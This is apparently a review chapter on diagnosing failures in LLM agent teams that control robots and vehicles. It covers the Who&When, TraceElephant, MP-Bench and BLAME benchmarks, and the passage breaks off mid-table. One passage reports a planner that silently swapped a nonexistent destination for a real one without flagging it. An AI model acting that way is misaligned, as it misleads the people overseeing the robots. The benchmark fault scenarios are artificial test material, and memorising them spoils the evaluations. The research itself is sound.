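# Diagnosing failures in teams of language-model agents that run robots and vehicles

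## Language-model teams in robots and vehicles, and what diagnosis means

A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on text that generates text. That text can be a plan or a command, so researchers have begun to use LLMs to direct robots and experimental vehicles. An LLM becomes an agent once it has a role, a memory and actions it can take. Several agents that share a task and exchange messages or results form a multi-agent system, which is embodied if it senses and acts in the physical world or in a simulation of it. One example is a drone that searches for a casualty and a ground robot that waits for the drone to send the casualty's position.

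Diagnosing a failure in such a team means establishing which component caused it, when, and how. Diagnosis relies on the trajectory, the time-ordered record of a run's messages, actions, observations and, if the operator kept it, sensor data.

### How an embodied team works

A person states a goal in ordinary language, and a planning agent splits it into steps and assigns each step to a robot. Perception software turns camera images and other sensor data into descriptions that the planner can read. This software is often a vision-language model, which takes images or video as well as text and outputs text. Skills, which are ready-made routines such as "pick up" or "drive to", convert each step into motor commands. People may later answer a question or take over.

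*DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives each robot in a mixed team its own LLM agent. The robots first describe their abilities to one another, propose ways to divide the work and elect a leader. At each step after that, software translates a robot's surroundings, the state of its gripper and any messages into text, and its LLM picks one action from a fixed list (navigate, pick, place, communicate, wait and a few others). The robot carries out the action, and a short text report of success or the reason for failure goes into a memory that holds only the most recent steps. At intervals the team confers and the leader revises the plan.

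The LLM in this design works from sentences written by other software, not directly from images or force readings. Any error in those sentences is presented to it as fact.

A plan can also read well but be physically impossible. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) notes that the robot may lack the ability or the battery charge, or another robot may already be using the same resource. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, therefore did not let their planner move anything. A rule-based program, the Robot Orchestrator, checks each step just before it is sent. It checks that the robot has the skill, the arguments are valid and match the user's request, the step is the next one the workflow allows, and the robot is in a fit state. It also checks that any value that only becomes known during the run,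 such as the casualty's position, is available.

They tested this on a simulated drone and rover in 20 scenarios, eight of which contained a deliberate fault. A planner with all the rules in its prompt but nothing to enforce them had a false-dispatch rate of 23%, and six of the eight faults led to robot motion. With the orchestrator, the false-dispatch rate fell to zero. The sample is small, and the check covers only what its designers wrote into it, so it would not catch a failed grasp during an approved "pick up" action.

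Liu and colleagues also asked a planner to take a cube to a "rooftop helipad" that did not exist. The planner invented a skill when it had little information, which anyone reading the log would spot, but when it had full information it substituted a real location, the drop-off point, without flagging the change. Better-informed planners made fewer errors, but some of the remaining errors were harder to see.

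### Research systems and products in 2026

Most teams of this kind are research systems. Liu and colleagues ran two trials on real hardware, a humanoid and a four-legged robot, and make no statistical claim from them. In *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 400 publications and found that driving systems are still evaluated mostly in simulation, on curated benchmarks and offline. They add that coordination by large pretrained models has no verifiable real-time safety guarantees in open traffic.

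Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 is the system closest to the boundary between research and product. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced it in July as a model for directing tools and several robots at once. It plans, while lower-level models move the machines. Clubic's *Google dévoile Gemini Robotics ER‑2* describes a demonstration with a humanoid and a robot arm. Developers can use the planner in Google AI Studio, but at launch only early-access partners could get the motor-control models, according to Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2*. In Google DeepMind's own tests, reported in Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, the humanoid succeeded in picking up objects 68.4% of the time from a table and 45.7% of the time from the floor. At those rates, a bad grasp is a serious possibility whenever a task fails. A newer motor-control model followed in November, and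 *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable.

Products in daily use are simpler. Constantin (2026), in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*, reports that the robotics company Nomagic runs a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movement, in working warehouses. Nomagic claims the model halved the human interventions its robots need. The article doesn't describe a team of agents. Amazon has a version of its Proteus cart-moving robot that takes orders in plain language. It is in the company's labs, with use in Europe planned for the first half of 2027, according to Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*. The logistics firm GXO may take up to 1,000 humanoid robots over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to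 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The multi-agent design in NVIDIA's *Multi-Agent Warehouse AI Command Layer Enables Operational Excellence and Supply Chain Intelligence* is a reference system whose agents advise warehouse staff. None of these accounts describes several LLM agents deciding among themselves which robot moves what in routine commercial work.

### A dropped box

In an invented example of the diagnosis problem, a warehouse has one planning agent and two robots. Robot A carries boxes, and Robot B slides them to the front of the shelf so that Robot A can reach them. A worker asks for a box at the packing bench, and 26 seconds later the box is on the floor with its contents broken. The log follows.

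| Seconds | Component | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Worker | Requests the box at the packing bench |
| 2 | Vision-language model | "Medium carton, about 4 kg" |
| 5 | Planning agent | Robot B to slide the box forward; Robot A to carry it alone, light-load grip |
| 14 | Robot B | Arm force suggests about 9 kg; sends a warning to Robot A |
| 16 | Robot A, gripper | Closes at 70% of the commanded force; "pick succeeded" |
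| 19 | Robot A, agent | Receives the warning; continues |
| 24 | Robot A, wheels | Crosses a joint in the floor |
| 26 | Robot A, gripper | "Place failed: gripper empty" |

The most obvious possible cause is the wrong weight estimate. With the correct weight, the planner might have sent both robots or chosen a stronger grip. But the warning also took five seconds to arrive. If it had taken one second, Robot A would have received it before closing the gripper. The gripper was also weak, perhaps because of worn parts. Whether full force would have held a 9 kg box over the floor joint depends on the friction between the pad and the cardboard and on the size of the jolt, and no sensor recorded either. Finally, Robot A received the correct weight five seconds before it reached the joint but kept driving.

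Each explanation calls for a different repair: a better way to weigh boxes, a faster channel for warnings, new gripper pads, or a rule that a robot stops when a load turns out heavier than planned. The log does not show which explanation is right, partly because its vocabulary is limited. The last entry follows the pattern of the failure reports in Yu and colleagues' system, which include one for an empty gripper at the moment of placing but none for an object that slips on the way.

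Researchers who work on text-only agents disagree even in principle about how to assign blame in a case like this. *DCFA* (2026) looks for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure, which here is probably the weight estimate at second 2. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent lets it through, the paper attributes the failure to the checker. By that rule, the blame here falls on Robot A at second 19, provided that responding to warnings was its job. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes from its experiments that a failure can have several plausible causes, with no single correct answer. That conclusion may be premature for the box, because some of the disagreement comes from missing measurements, and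 a friction test on the pads could resolve that part.

*Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the problem to the architecture. When each robot contains several agents, a fault may lie inside one robot, between robots or with the human supervisors, and the record does not clearly separate these cases. The paper proposes that each robot act towards the fleet as one agent. This would make it easier to establish that Robot A dropped the box, but someone would still have to examine the robot's internal record to know whether to check the pads or the software.

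### Detecting, attributing, explaining, verifying

Diagnosis in practice runs through four stages, and success at one does not carry over to the next.

Detection means establishing that something went wrong. This is easy when a box is lying on the floor, but many failures are less obvious, and machines judge some aspects of their own progress better than others. Innovation Post reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 was 57.4% accurate at placing a task in one of five bands of completion, but 91.3% accurate at finding the moment when an action should stop or has finished.

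Attribution means identifying the component, and usually the step, that caused the failure. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, explain that this is hard even for software agents that don't control physical machines, because a wrong decision at step 7 may only become visible at step 50, after many other decisions have built on it.

An explanation adds the mechanism behind a failure. "The weight estimate was wrong" is only an attribution, whereas "the model estimates weight from the size of the carton, so it will underestimate any small, dense box" is an explanation. The explanation is far more useful because the operator can use it to identify other boxes at risk. A full diagnosis needs both attribution and explanation, in enough detail to guide a repair.

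Verification means checking whether the repair worked. Suppose the operator adds a safety margin to every weight estimate and the next 100 carries go well. If one carton in 200 is small and dense, and such cartons turn up at random, there is a 61% chance that none appeared among those 100, so the clean record would be weak evidence that the repair worked. A better test is to put such cartons on the shelf on purpose. This is an example of fault injection, in which engineers cause a known fault so that they know the correct diagnosis in advance. They can also try counterfactual replay, which means rerunning the failed episode with one thing changed, for example using the same box with new pads.

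All four stages concern causal responsibility, which is separate from legal or moral responsibility. The vision-language model may have caused the drop, but a model cannot owe anyone compensation. Its supplier might, depending on contracts, warnings and what the supplier could have foreseen. If the supplier had told the warehouse never to use the model to estimate weights, the model could be the cause and the warehouse at fault. A maintenance firm that skipped a pad inspection has neglected its duty even if new pads would have made no difference. Technical papers confuse the two kinds of responsibility when they call a component "responsible". The rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* depends on what the checker was supposed to do, so applying it requires a judgement about duties as well as causes.

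### What physical settings add

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* assumes that exactly one component acts at each step. That assumption fails in the warehouse between seconds 14 and 19, when the warning is in transit while the gripper closes and the robot drives off. The diagnosis depends on the order of these events, which can't be established without knowing whether the robots' clocks agree. If Robot B's clock runs three seconds behind Robot A's, the warning Robot B logged at second 14 was sent at second 17 by Robot A's clock, one second after the gripper closed. Even an instant message would then have arrived too late to prevent the grasp, so the case for blaming the slow channel would be much weaker. Faster systems make the overlap worse. Clubic reports that a robot using Gemini Robotics ER 2 keeps moving while the model works out the next step, so the scene may have changed by the time the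 decision takes effect.

Sensors also introduce errors, and a language model can hide them. In one simulated fault, Liu and colleagues corrupted the coordinates that the drone sent. Without enforcement, the planner inferred an approximate position from the surrounding text and sent the rover there. An investigator who read only the command would see an ordinary-looking destination and no sign of a sensor fault.

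A program can usually repeat a failed software call, as Liu and colleagues point out, but a physical action may be impossible to undo. The drop also alters the evidence, because the carton is now crushed and nobody can test how it sat in the gripper.

Investigators also can't repeat the episode exactly. Huo and colleagues note that LLM agents may act differently on identical input, so developers can't be sure whether they have found a real defect or a chance result of sampling. A robot adds further variation, from its battery charge to the exact angle of its grip. If Robot A repeats the trip and the box doesn't fall, that is weak evidence that anything has been fixed. An investigator would need many runs, each of which takes time and might damage a box.

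### The claim that trust requires diagnosis

One argument that diagnosis is worth the effort, despite these difficulties, is that trust depends on it. A deployer who cannot say why a system failed cannot know whether the failure will recur, where else it could occur, or whether a repair worked. In the warehouse example, if the operator replaces the pads when the weight estimate was at fault, the next dense box will fall too, and the operator will have learnt nothing about the other sites that use the same model.

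Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of LLM agent teams. They argue that local errors spread from agent to agent, making their origin hard to find, and that without reliable diagnosis, attempts at improvement have no direction. Huo and colleagues call it a critical risk to deploy an agent in an important business process without the means to audit it. Both groups reason mainly from software agents, and neither supports its argument with a comparison between deployers who diagnosed their failures and those who did not.

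The rival view is that measuring outcomes is enough. On this view, the warehouse should count drops per 10,000 carries and keep the robots if they drop boxes less often than human workers do over a long enough period, even if no one ever finds out why this box fell.

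## Who&When: naming the responsible agent from text logs

The claim that trust requires diagnosis matters in practice only if people or programs can diagnose failures correctly. Most measurements of how often they succeed come from teams of agents that work entirely in software, searching the web, reading files and writing code to answer a question. These teams should be easier to diagnose than the warehouse robots because their agents take turns, nearly everything they do leaves a text record, and the question has a known answer.

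*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined the task that most later studies use. A program receives the log of a failed run and must name the agent at fault and the step at which that agent went wrong. The paper's dataset of such logs is called Who&When.

### The decisive error

At each step $t$, exactly one agent, $\phi(t)$, takes an action $a_t$, which moves the system from state $s_t$ to the next state. A run is therefore a single sequence, the trajectory

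$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T).$$

The outcome function $Z$ equals 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now take a mistake that agent $i$ made at step $t$. An intervention keeps everything before step $t$ as it was, replaces $a_t$ with a correct action and adjusts the later actions to fit. This produces a new trajectory, $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is decisive if the change turns failure into success:

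$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = Z(\tau)\,\bigl(1 - Z(\tau^{(i,t)})\bigr) = 1.$$

In every other case the indicator $\Delta$ is 0. A run can contain several decisive errors, and the definition selects the earliest:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\,\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1} t.$$

Agent-level accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method names $i^*$. Step-level accuracy is the share in which it names $t^*$.

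Suppose a user asks a team of agents what three nights in a hotel cost in June. The right answer is €300, but the team answers €360.

| Step | Agent | Action | Effect of correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Assigns the search and the sum | Nothing to correct |
| 2 | Searcher | Reports the July rate, €120, instead of the June rate, €100 | The answer becomes €300 |
| 3 | Calculator | Multiplies €120 by three | Nothing to correct |
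| 4 | Checker | Approves €360 without checking the month | The searcher tries again and the answer becomes €300 |

The searcher's and checker's errors are both decisive, but the searcher's came first, so the definition gives (searcher, 2). *Seeing the Whole Elephant* uses the point at which failure became inevitable, so its rule would give the checker.

Which step counts as decisive can depend on how later actions are treated. Suppose the calculator had also mistakenly written €350. If someone corrected the rate and let the team continue, the calculator might repeat its mistake and the run would still fail. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the later actions "to ensure correctness", which removes the second mistake and keeps step 2 decisive. Their label identifies the point from which a team that made no further mistakes would have succeeded. A developer usually wants to know whether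 this particular team would have succeeded, which is a harder question. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same benchmark but describes the later steps as following from the correction without further adjustment, which is closer to what the developer wants. The difference doesn't affect the scores, because the labels come from experts who read the logs and judged what a correction would have done.

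### 184 failures and 84 hours of reading

The logs come from 127 systems. A program called CaptainAgent built 126 of them, each for a different question, and each contributed one failed log of at most ten steps. These logs form the algorithm-generated subset. The other system, Magentic-One, is a team of five agents that its developers designed by hand, and it supplied the 58 logs of the hand-crafted subset. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports an average of 8.7 steps for the algorithm-generated logs and 51.6 for the hand-crafted ones. The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two test sets of realistic research tasks.

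Three experts on AI agents divided up the 184 logs. For each log, they named one agent, one step and a reason, and noted whether they were certain. They were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their own labels, and discussed those cases until they agreed. They then checked one another's labels. The work took 84.3 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. If an agent had used a web browser, the expert had to visit the same pages to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Because only one expert read each log in the first round, the dataset can't show how often three experts working alone would have chosen the same step.

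One log from the algorithm-generated subset shows why they hesitated. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a user wanted an estimate of earnings from collecting bottles, based on Wikipedia. A recycling agent tried several times to retrieve the bottle prices and failed. A validation agent then used an assumed price, and the team gave a wrong answer. Xia and colleagues place the decisive error at the assumption. But the failed searches came earlier, and if one had succeeded, the run probably would have too. The assumption is the earliest decisive error only if the failed searches were not mistakes, for instance because the article contained no price, and the text of the log may not be enough to determine that.

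### The 2025 results

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to read a log. In the all-at-once method, the model receives the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it receives the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it labels as a mistake. In binary search, it picks the half of the log that it predicts contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains.

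The researchers ran each method with and without the correct answer to the original question. A developer working through a test set has that answer, but someone investigating a deployed system often doesn't. The table gives the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o in per cent, first at the agent level and then at the step level.

| Method | Algorithm-generated, with answer | Algorithm-generated, no answer | Hand-crafted, with answer | Hand-crafted, no answer |
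|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 / 19.1 | 29.1 / 19.1 | 12.0 / 4.2 | 12.0 / 4.2 |
| All-at-once | 54.3 / 12.5 | 51.1 / 13.5 | 55.2 / 5.3 | 53.4 / 3.5 |
| Step-by-step | 35.2 / 25.5 | 26.0 / 15.3 | 34.5 / 7.0 | 32.8 / 8.8 |
| Binary search | 44.1 / 24.0 | 30.1 / 16.6 | 51.7 / 6.9 | 36.2 / 6.9 |

The paper's two headline results are averages over the four conditions and come from different methods. All-at-once was best at naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and step-by-step was best at naming the step, with 14.2%. When the methods weren't given the task's correct answer, all three found the right step in the algorithm-generated logs less often than a random guess would have.

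Zhang and colleagues attribute the methods' different results to how much of the log the model sees. Comparing agents requires the whole log, but models have trouble picking out one detail from a long text. The step-by-step method keeps the text short, but it judges each step without knowing what followed and stops at the first false alarm. On the hand-crafted logs, combining the two methods raised step-level accuracy to 12.3%. All-at-once chose the agent, then step-by-step searched only that agent's actions. The combination used about 149,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 17,000 for all-at-once alone.

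Step-level accuracy fell to nearly zero for every method on long logs of 93 to 130 steps. Accepting any answer within five steps of the right one raised the all-at-once score on hand-crafted logs to 43.1%. An answer that close could still save an engineer some reading in a log of 130 steps, but in a log of 17 steps the accepted range can cover most of the run. Two models trained to reason at length, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, did not solve the problem either, reaching at most 13.8% step-level accuracy on the hand-crafted logs.

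### Why totals came out better than single cases

Zhang and colleagues also counted how many failures each method attributed to each agent in Magentic-One. All three methods attributed the most failures to WebSurfer, the web-browsing agent, as did the experts. Two of the methods also identified the two agents most often responsible.

Totals can rank agents correctly even when many individual diagnoses are wrong, because some of the errors cancel out. Suppose four agents caused 60, 25, 10 and 5 of a team's 100 failures, and a method identifies the right agent 55% of the time and spreads its wrong answers evenly over the other three. It would attribute about 39, 25, 19 and 17 failures to the four agents. The order is correct, although 45 of the 100 diagnoses are wrong.

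This works only if the errors don't all fall on the same agent, and there is evidence that some do. Xia and colleagues found that WebSurfer in the hand-crafted logs and a verification agent in the algorithm-generated ones were among the agents that methods most often blamed wrongly. They attribute this to earlier mistakes first becoming visible when an agent retrieves or checks information. Both agents were also often the true cause of failure, so a method with this bias would rank WebSurfer first partly by accident, as would a rule that always blamed WebSurfer. The totals may still help a developer decide which agent to work on first, but they are little help in explaining a single accident.

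Another way to study large numbers of failures is to sort them by kind. MAST, a failure taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, does this for whole runs. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* reports that MAST's dataset covers 1,600 runs and does not identify the step that caused each failure. A developer could learn from it which kinds of failure are common but would still have to find the mistake in any particular log.

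### Accuracy in late 2026

Since 2025, step-level accuracy has roughly tripled on the algorithm-generated logs and roughly quadrupled on the hand-crafted ones. Some of the gain comes from methods that organise a log before a model judges it, and some from better models.

Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and traces backwards through the steps that supplied information to it. It then works forwards to mark where an error entered, spread or was corrected. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents repeat an action without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps. A model then judges, without rerunning anything, which correction would have saved the run. The search for loops matters most on the algorithm-generated logs, where step-level accuracy fell from 50.0% to 33.3% without it.

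In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the simpler method of asking recent models directly. The table compares some of their results with EMFA's, again with agent-level accuracy first.

| Method and model | Correct answer supplied? | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMFA with GPT-4o | No | 66.7 / 50.0 | 74.1 / 32.8 |
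| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | Not stated | 65.1 / 52.4 | 67.9 / 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | Not stated | 61.9 / 46.0 | 78.6 / 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Not stated | 66.7 / 50.8 | 82.1 / 35.7 |

A good method in late 2026 therefore names the right agent in about two-thirds of the algorithm-generated logs and the right step in about half of them. For the hand-crafted logs, the figures are roughly three-quarters and just over a third. Someone who repaired the step the method named would still be working on the wrong one in most of the long logs.

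The ranking of the methods is much less certain than the overall improvement. EMFA leads CHIEF, the previous best method, by 3.45 percentage points on the hand-crafted logs, or two logs out of 58. Zheng and colleagues' percentages match test sets of 63 and 28 logs, so Opus 4.8 beats Opus 5 in step accuracy on the hand-crafted logs by one log. Who&When has been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on its logs and labels, which would inflate their scores.

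Comparisons across papers are even less reliable. Liao and colleagues list a step-level accuracy of 37.3% for the AgenTracer method on algorithm-generated logs, but it never exceeds 11.9% in Xia and colleagues' tests. For methods without complete public code, Liao and colleagues used the published figures when these were higher than the results of their own reruns. Xia and colleagues reran AgenTracer with four different models on a smaller test set.

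Xia and colleagues' own method, AgentLocate, trains the model that makes the diagnosis. A judge model proposes an agent and a step, three evaluator models review the proposal, and their comments are used to train the judge. Using Qwen-7B, a small open model, AgentLocate identified the responsible agent in 69.0% of algorithm-generated logs and the step in 38.1%, without being given the correct answer. Without this training, the same model identified the agent in 31.0% and the step in 19.1% when given each whole log at once. This test set was also small, at about 42 logs.

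Luo and colleagues made a fairer comparison by rerunning ten methods under one setup. Their method, CoLFA, starts from the final result and follows handoffs between agents and numbers and phrases that recur from step to step. It uses these links to choose which parts of the log a model should read in detail. In their four main settings, it found the exact step more often than the best rival by 1.8 to 3.3 points. The bigger advance is that it used 66% to 90% fewer tokens. They supplied the correct answers for Who&When and pooled its two subsets, so their scores don't belong in the table above. Two of the settings used a larger dataset, LongRCA, whose 1,140 logs average 156 steps. In those settings, CoLFA's margin over the best rival was small but unlikely to be due to chance.

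Zheng and colleagues also investigated why models do so poorly. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to find the failing step from the internal activations of small open models. For Qwen 7B on algorithm-generated logs, the probe was right 47.6% of the time, against 14.3% for the best prompt. They conclude that the model has information about the failure that is missing from its answers. This is plausible, but the probe was trained on labelled failures and the prompted model was given none, so the probe may partly have learnt which kinds of step tend to carry the label in this dataset. In a second experiment, they strengthened the link between the parts of the model that attend to the failing step and the parts that produce the answer. The accuracy of Qwen 7B's own answers then rose to 30.2%. This supports their conclusion better, although they also used labelled logs to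 choose which parts to link.

### Can one failure have several correct diagnoses?

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* claims that a failure may have no single correct diagnosis. It bases this on MP-Bench, a dataset of 289 logs from CaptainAgent and Magentic-One on the same two sets of questions that Who&When uses. Three experts spent 346 hours reading every log independently, and they didn't have to agree. They marked each step as failure-inducing or not, gave a reason, and described what the agent should have done instead.

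Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by one. Some of these differences concern strategy. In the paper's opening example, one analyst thinks the team should have searched the web first, while another thinks writing code first was acceptable. Because they disagree about what a correct run would have looked like, they also disagree about where this one went wrong.

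In MP-Bench, a model therefore ranks the steps, and its ranking is compared with the experts' ranking, which puts the steps with the most marks first. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the list. Each model read each log three times, and the researchers combined its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-crafted systems and 0.79 on automatically generated ones, against 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining models from different companies gave slightly higher scores. The paper concludes that earlier work mistook a weakness in the benchmark it used for a weakness in the models.

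The evidence doesn't support that strong a claim. The experts judged every step and had no rule for choosing among the steps they marked. In the hotel example, one expert might mark only the searcher's error while another also marks the checker's at step 4. MP-Bench would record a disagreement about step 4 even if both experts agreed that the searcher made the earliest decisive error. Zhang and colleagues already allow for several decisive errors in their definition and choose the first by convention.

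The score of 0.44 also can't be compared with a step-level accuracy of 14.2%, because a ranking earns partial credit, and the paper does not score the same answers both ways. Zheng and colleagues' results also count against the paper's conclusion. Recent models found the right step in about half of the algorithm-generated logs under the original rule of one correct answer, so weak models were probably part of the problem in 2025.

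The disagreement about strategy is harder to dismiss, because choosing the earliest error gives a unique answer only if the experts agree on which actions were errors, and in MP-Bench they often didn't. In those cases, a ranked list of candidate steps with reasons represents the disagreement more accurately than a single name, and it may be more useful to a developer who can test several repairs.

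### What a fuller record adds

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* raises a different objection, that the Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it had received, such as its instructions and the messages it could see. The paper estimates that developers using only these logs could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the 184 failures.

The TraceElephant dataset contains 220 failures from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single-agent system for repairing software. Each record includes the inputs to every step, the available tool logs, the agents' configuration and the system's design. It also comes with a working copy of the system, so an investigator can rerun the episode from a chosen step.

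The researchers could measure how much a piece of information helped by removing it from the same logs. The table shows results for a program that searches the logs for the information it needs and is also given the correct answer.

| Information available | Agent-level accuracy | Step-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without configuration and system design | 57% | 23% |
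| Without inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper describes the increase from 17% to 30% as a 76% improvement, which is a relative figure. The absolute gain is 13 percentage points. Rerunning the system to test suspected steps added another three points when the correct answer was available and 1.5 points when it wasn't. In this experiment, better records improved diagnosis far more than replay did, though replay is also useful for testing repairs.

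TraceElephant also provides evidence on how much annotators disagree. Its annotators worked from a shared definition, and their independent first-round labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. MP-Bench measures agreement differently, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But TraceElephant's figures suggest that experts with a shared definition and a detailed record agree fairly often, though they still dispute a good number of cases.

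Early mistakes were hard to find even with a full record of the run. In Magentic-One, step-level accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of a run and 52% for errors in the last third. The paper suggests that an early planning mistake may have no visible effect until a later step fails. An operator would most want to catch these early mistakes, since there is still time to stop the run.

### Where the definition fails for robots

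The function $\phi(t)$ assigns one agent to each step, but events in the warehouse overlap, so there is no single sequence in which to find the earliest error. The indicator $\Delta$ also considers correcting only one agent's action at a time. If two robots drop a box because both grip it too weakly, and a stronger grip by either one alone would not have held it, then $\Delta$ is zero for both. The set of decisive errors is then empty even though the box fell. The same problem arises with the simulated household robots.

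The methods in this section must also choose from the agents and steps in the log, so they cannot identify a worn gripper pad as the cause. Given the warehouse log, any of them would still name an agent, perhaps the vision-language model that misjudged the weight, and the answer would look just like a correct one. The Who&When experts faced a mild form of this problem when they had to check whether a website lacked the information an agent was looking for, but they could open the page and see. The log would not show the worn pad unless someone had fitted a sensor, so without one, someone would have to inspect the pad afterwards.

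Finally, applying the definition requires knowing what would have happened after a correction. In the hotel example, anyone can look up the June rate and redo the sum. But the warehouse log can't show whether closing the gripper at full force would have worked, so the model that judges corrections in EMFA's last stage would have to guess. Sometimes no correct action is available. By the time Robot A's agent has read the warning, the robot may be too close to the joint to stop, and braking hard could itself throw the box.

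## RehabTeam: a clinical agent team around a walking-therapy robot

A diagnostic method can identify a faulty sensor or a mistaken person as the cause of a failure only if its list of possible answers includes them. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) extends the list to include such causes. In this procedure, the agents of a failed team review the session themselves and vote on what caused the failure. To test it, the researchers built BLAME, a set of sessions in which they planted known faults in two agent teams. One team trades shares, and the other, RehabTeam, plans walking therapy for children with cerebral palsy, a movement disorder caused by early damage to the brain. The possible sources of failure in RehabTeam include a robot and a parent as well as three LLM agents.

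### The robot and its agents

The robot is Discover2Walk, which *Cable-Driven Exoskeleton for Ankle Rehabilitation in Children with Cerebral Palsy* (2025) describes. A child aged two to five stands inside a frame, wearing a hip brace and foot straps. Motors pull cables attached to the brace and straps to support part of the child's weight and guide the pelvis and ankles through each step. The frame either rolls on powered wheels or stands over a treadmill. The control software combines the robot's force with whatever effort the child can make.

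RehabTeam adds three agents to this robot. The Diagnosis Doctor assesses whether the therapy suits the child. The Chief of Rehabilitation selects and supervises a therapy plan, and the Physiotherapist monitors the sessions and interprets the robot's sensor data. The Chief and the Physiotherapist must choose one of four fixed plans or conclude that none is safe:

- Plan 1 trains rhythm and posture.
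- Plan 2 trains the senses that guide movement, including proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are.
- Plan 3 gradually reduces the robot's help.
- Plan 4 is a trap, an intense programme with no physiological monitoring and no adjustment to the patient.

A fault can originate in seven places: the three agents, the robot, the patient, the parent or guardian, and the communication channels.

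### Five planted faults

| Fault | What happens in the session |
|---|---|
| Doctor | Reports pain of 1 out of 10 when it is 3.5, and recommends Plan 3 while admitting that Plan 2 is designed for this child's proprioception |
| Chief | Chooses a suitable plan but sets five sessions a week, longer sessions and a faster treadmill progression |
| Physiotherapist | Recommends a suitable plan but at a frequency and intensity beyond the child's abilities, citing selected studies |
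| Robot sensor | Reports a proprioception score that doesn't fit the child's walking ability, and a pain score that differs from the clinical documents |
| Parent | Uses medical literature to press for more sessions than the protocol allows |

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues planted each of the five faults alone, nine of the ten possible pairs, and all five together. They ran each of these 15 scenarios ten times, for a total of 150 trials for every model and procedure. They never planted a fault in the patient or the communication channels, although both were possible answers.

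An answer is a list of seven ones and zeros, one for each place. There are $2^7 = 128$ such lists, and an answer counts as correct only if all seven entries are right. If only the robot was faulty, an answer that blames both the robot and the Doctor scores zero, the same as an answer that blames the parent.

The sensor fault shows why the longer list matters. The robot's data give the child 2 out of 8 for proprioception. A Doctor that trusts this number will record a serious deficit. A Chief that trusts the Doctor then has good reason to choose Plan 2, and the Physiotherapist to carry it out. The child is treated for a deficit that does not exist, but every agent reasoned correctly from what it received, so the correct answer in BLAME is the robot alone.

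The session contains two clues, both contradictions in its text that a careful reader can find without examining the robot. The child is at level III on a five-level scale of movement ability, which is inconsistent with such a low score, and the pain figures don't match.

### How POIROT reaches an answer

POIROT has five phases.

1. A language model reads a description of the system and lists the places where a fault could originate, with a note on what a fault in each place would look like in the log.
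2. Each agent reads its own part of the session log. It reviews its own behaviour and then that of the others, and either names suspects or reports that it found nothing wrong.
3. Each agent reads a summary of all these reports, including a list of the components that several agents suspect. It then questions the other agents, with a limit of eight model calls.
4. Each agent votes privately. It can mark one place, several or none.
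5. A formula combines the votes.

The formula gives agent $i$'s vote the weight

$$w_i = 0.25 + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{7}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of entries in which the vote differs from a list that marks only agent $i$ itself. An agent that blames only itself has a distance of 0 and a weight of 0.75. An agent that blames one other place has a distance of 2 and a weight of 0.607, and every further place it blames lowers the weight by 0.071. The score of each place is the sum of the weights of the agents that blamed it.

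The researchers wanted an agent's vote to count for more when it concerned something close to that agent. The formula does this only when an agent blames itself, because it treats everything else as equally distant. The Physiotherapist's vote on whether the robot is at fault therefore counts no more than the Doctor's, even though the Physiotherapist interprets the sensor data.

Suppose the agents cast these invented votes after the sensor fault.

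| Agent | Places blamed | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Robot | 2 | 0.607 |
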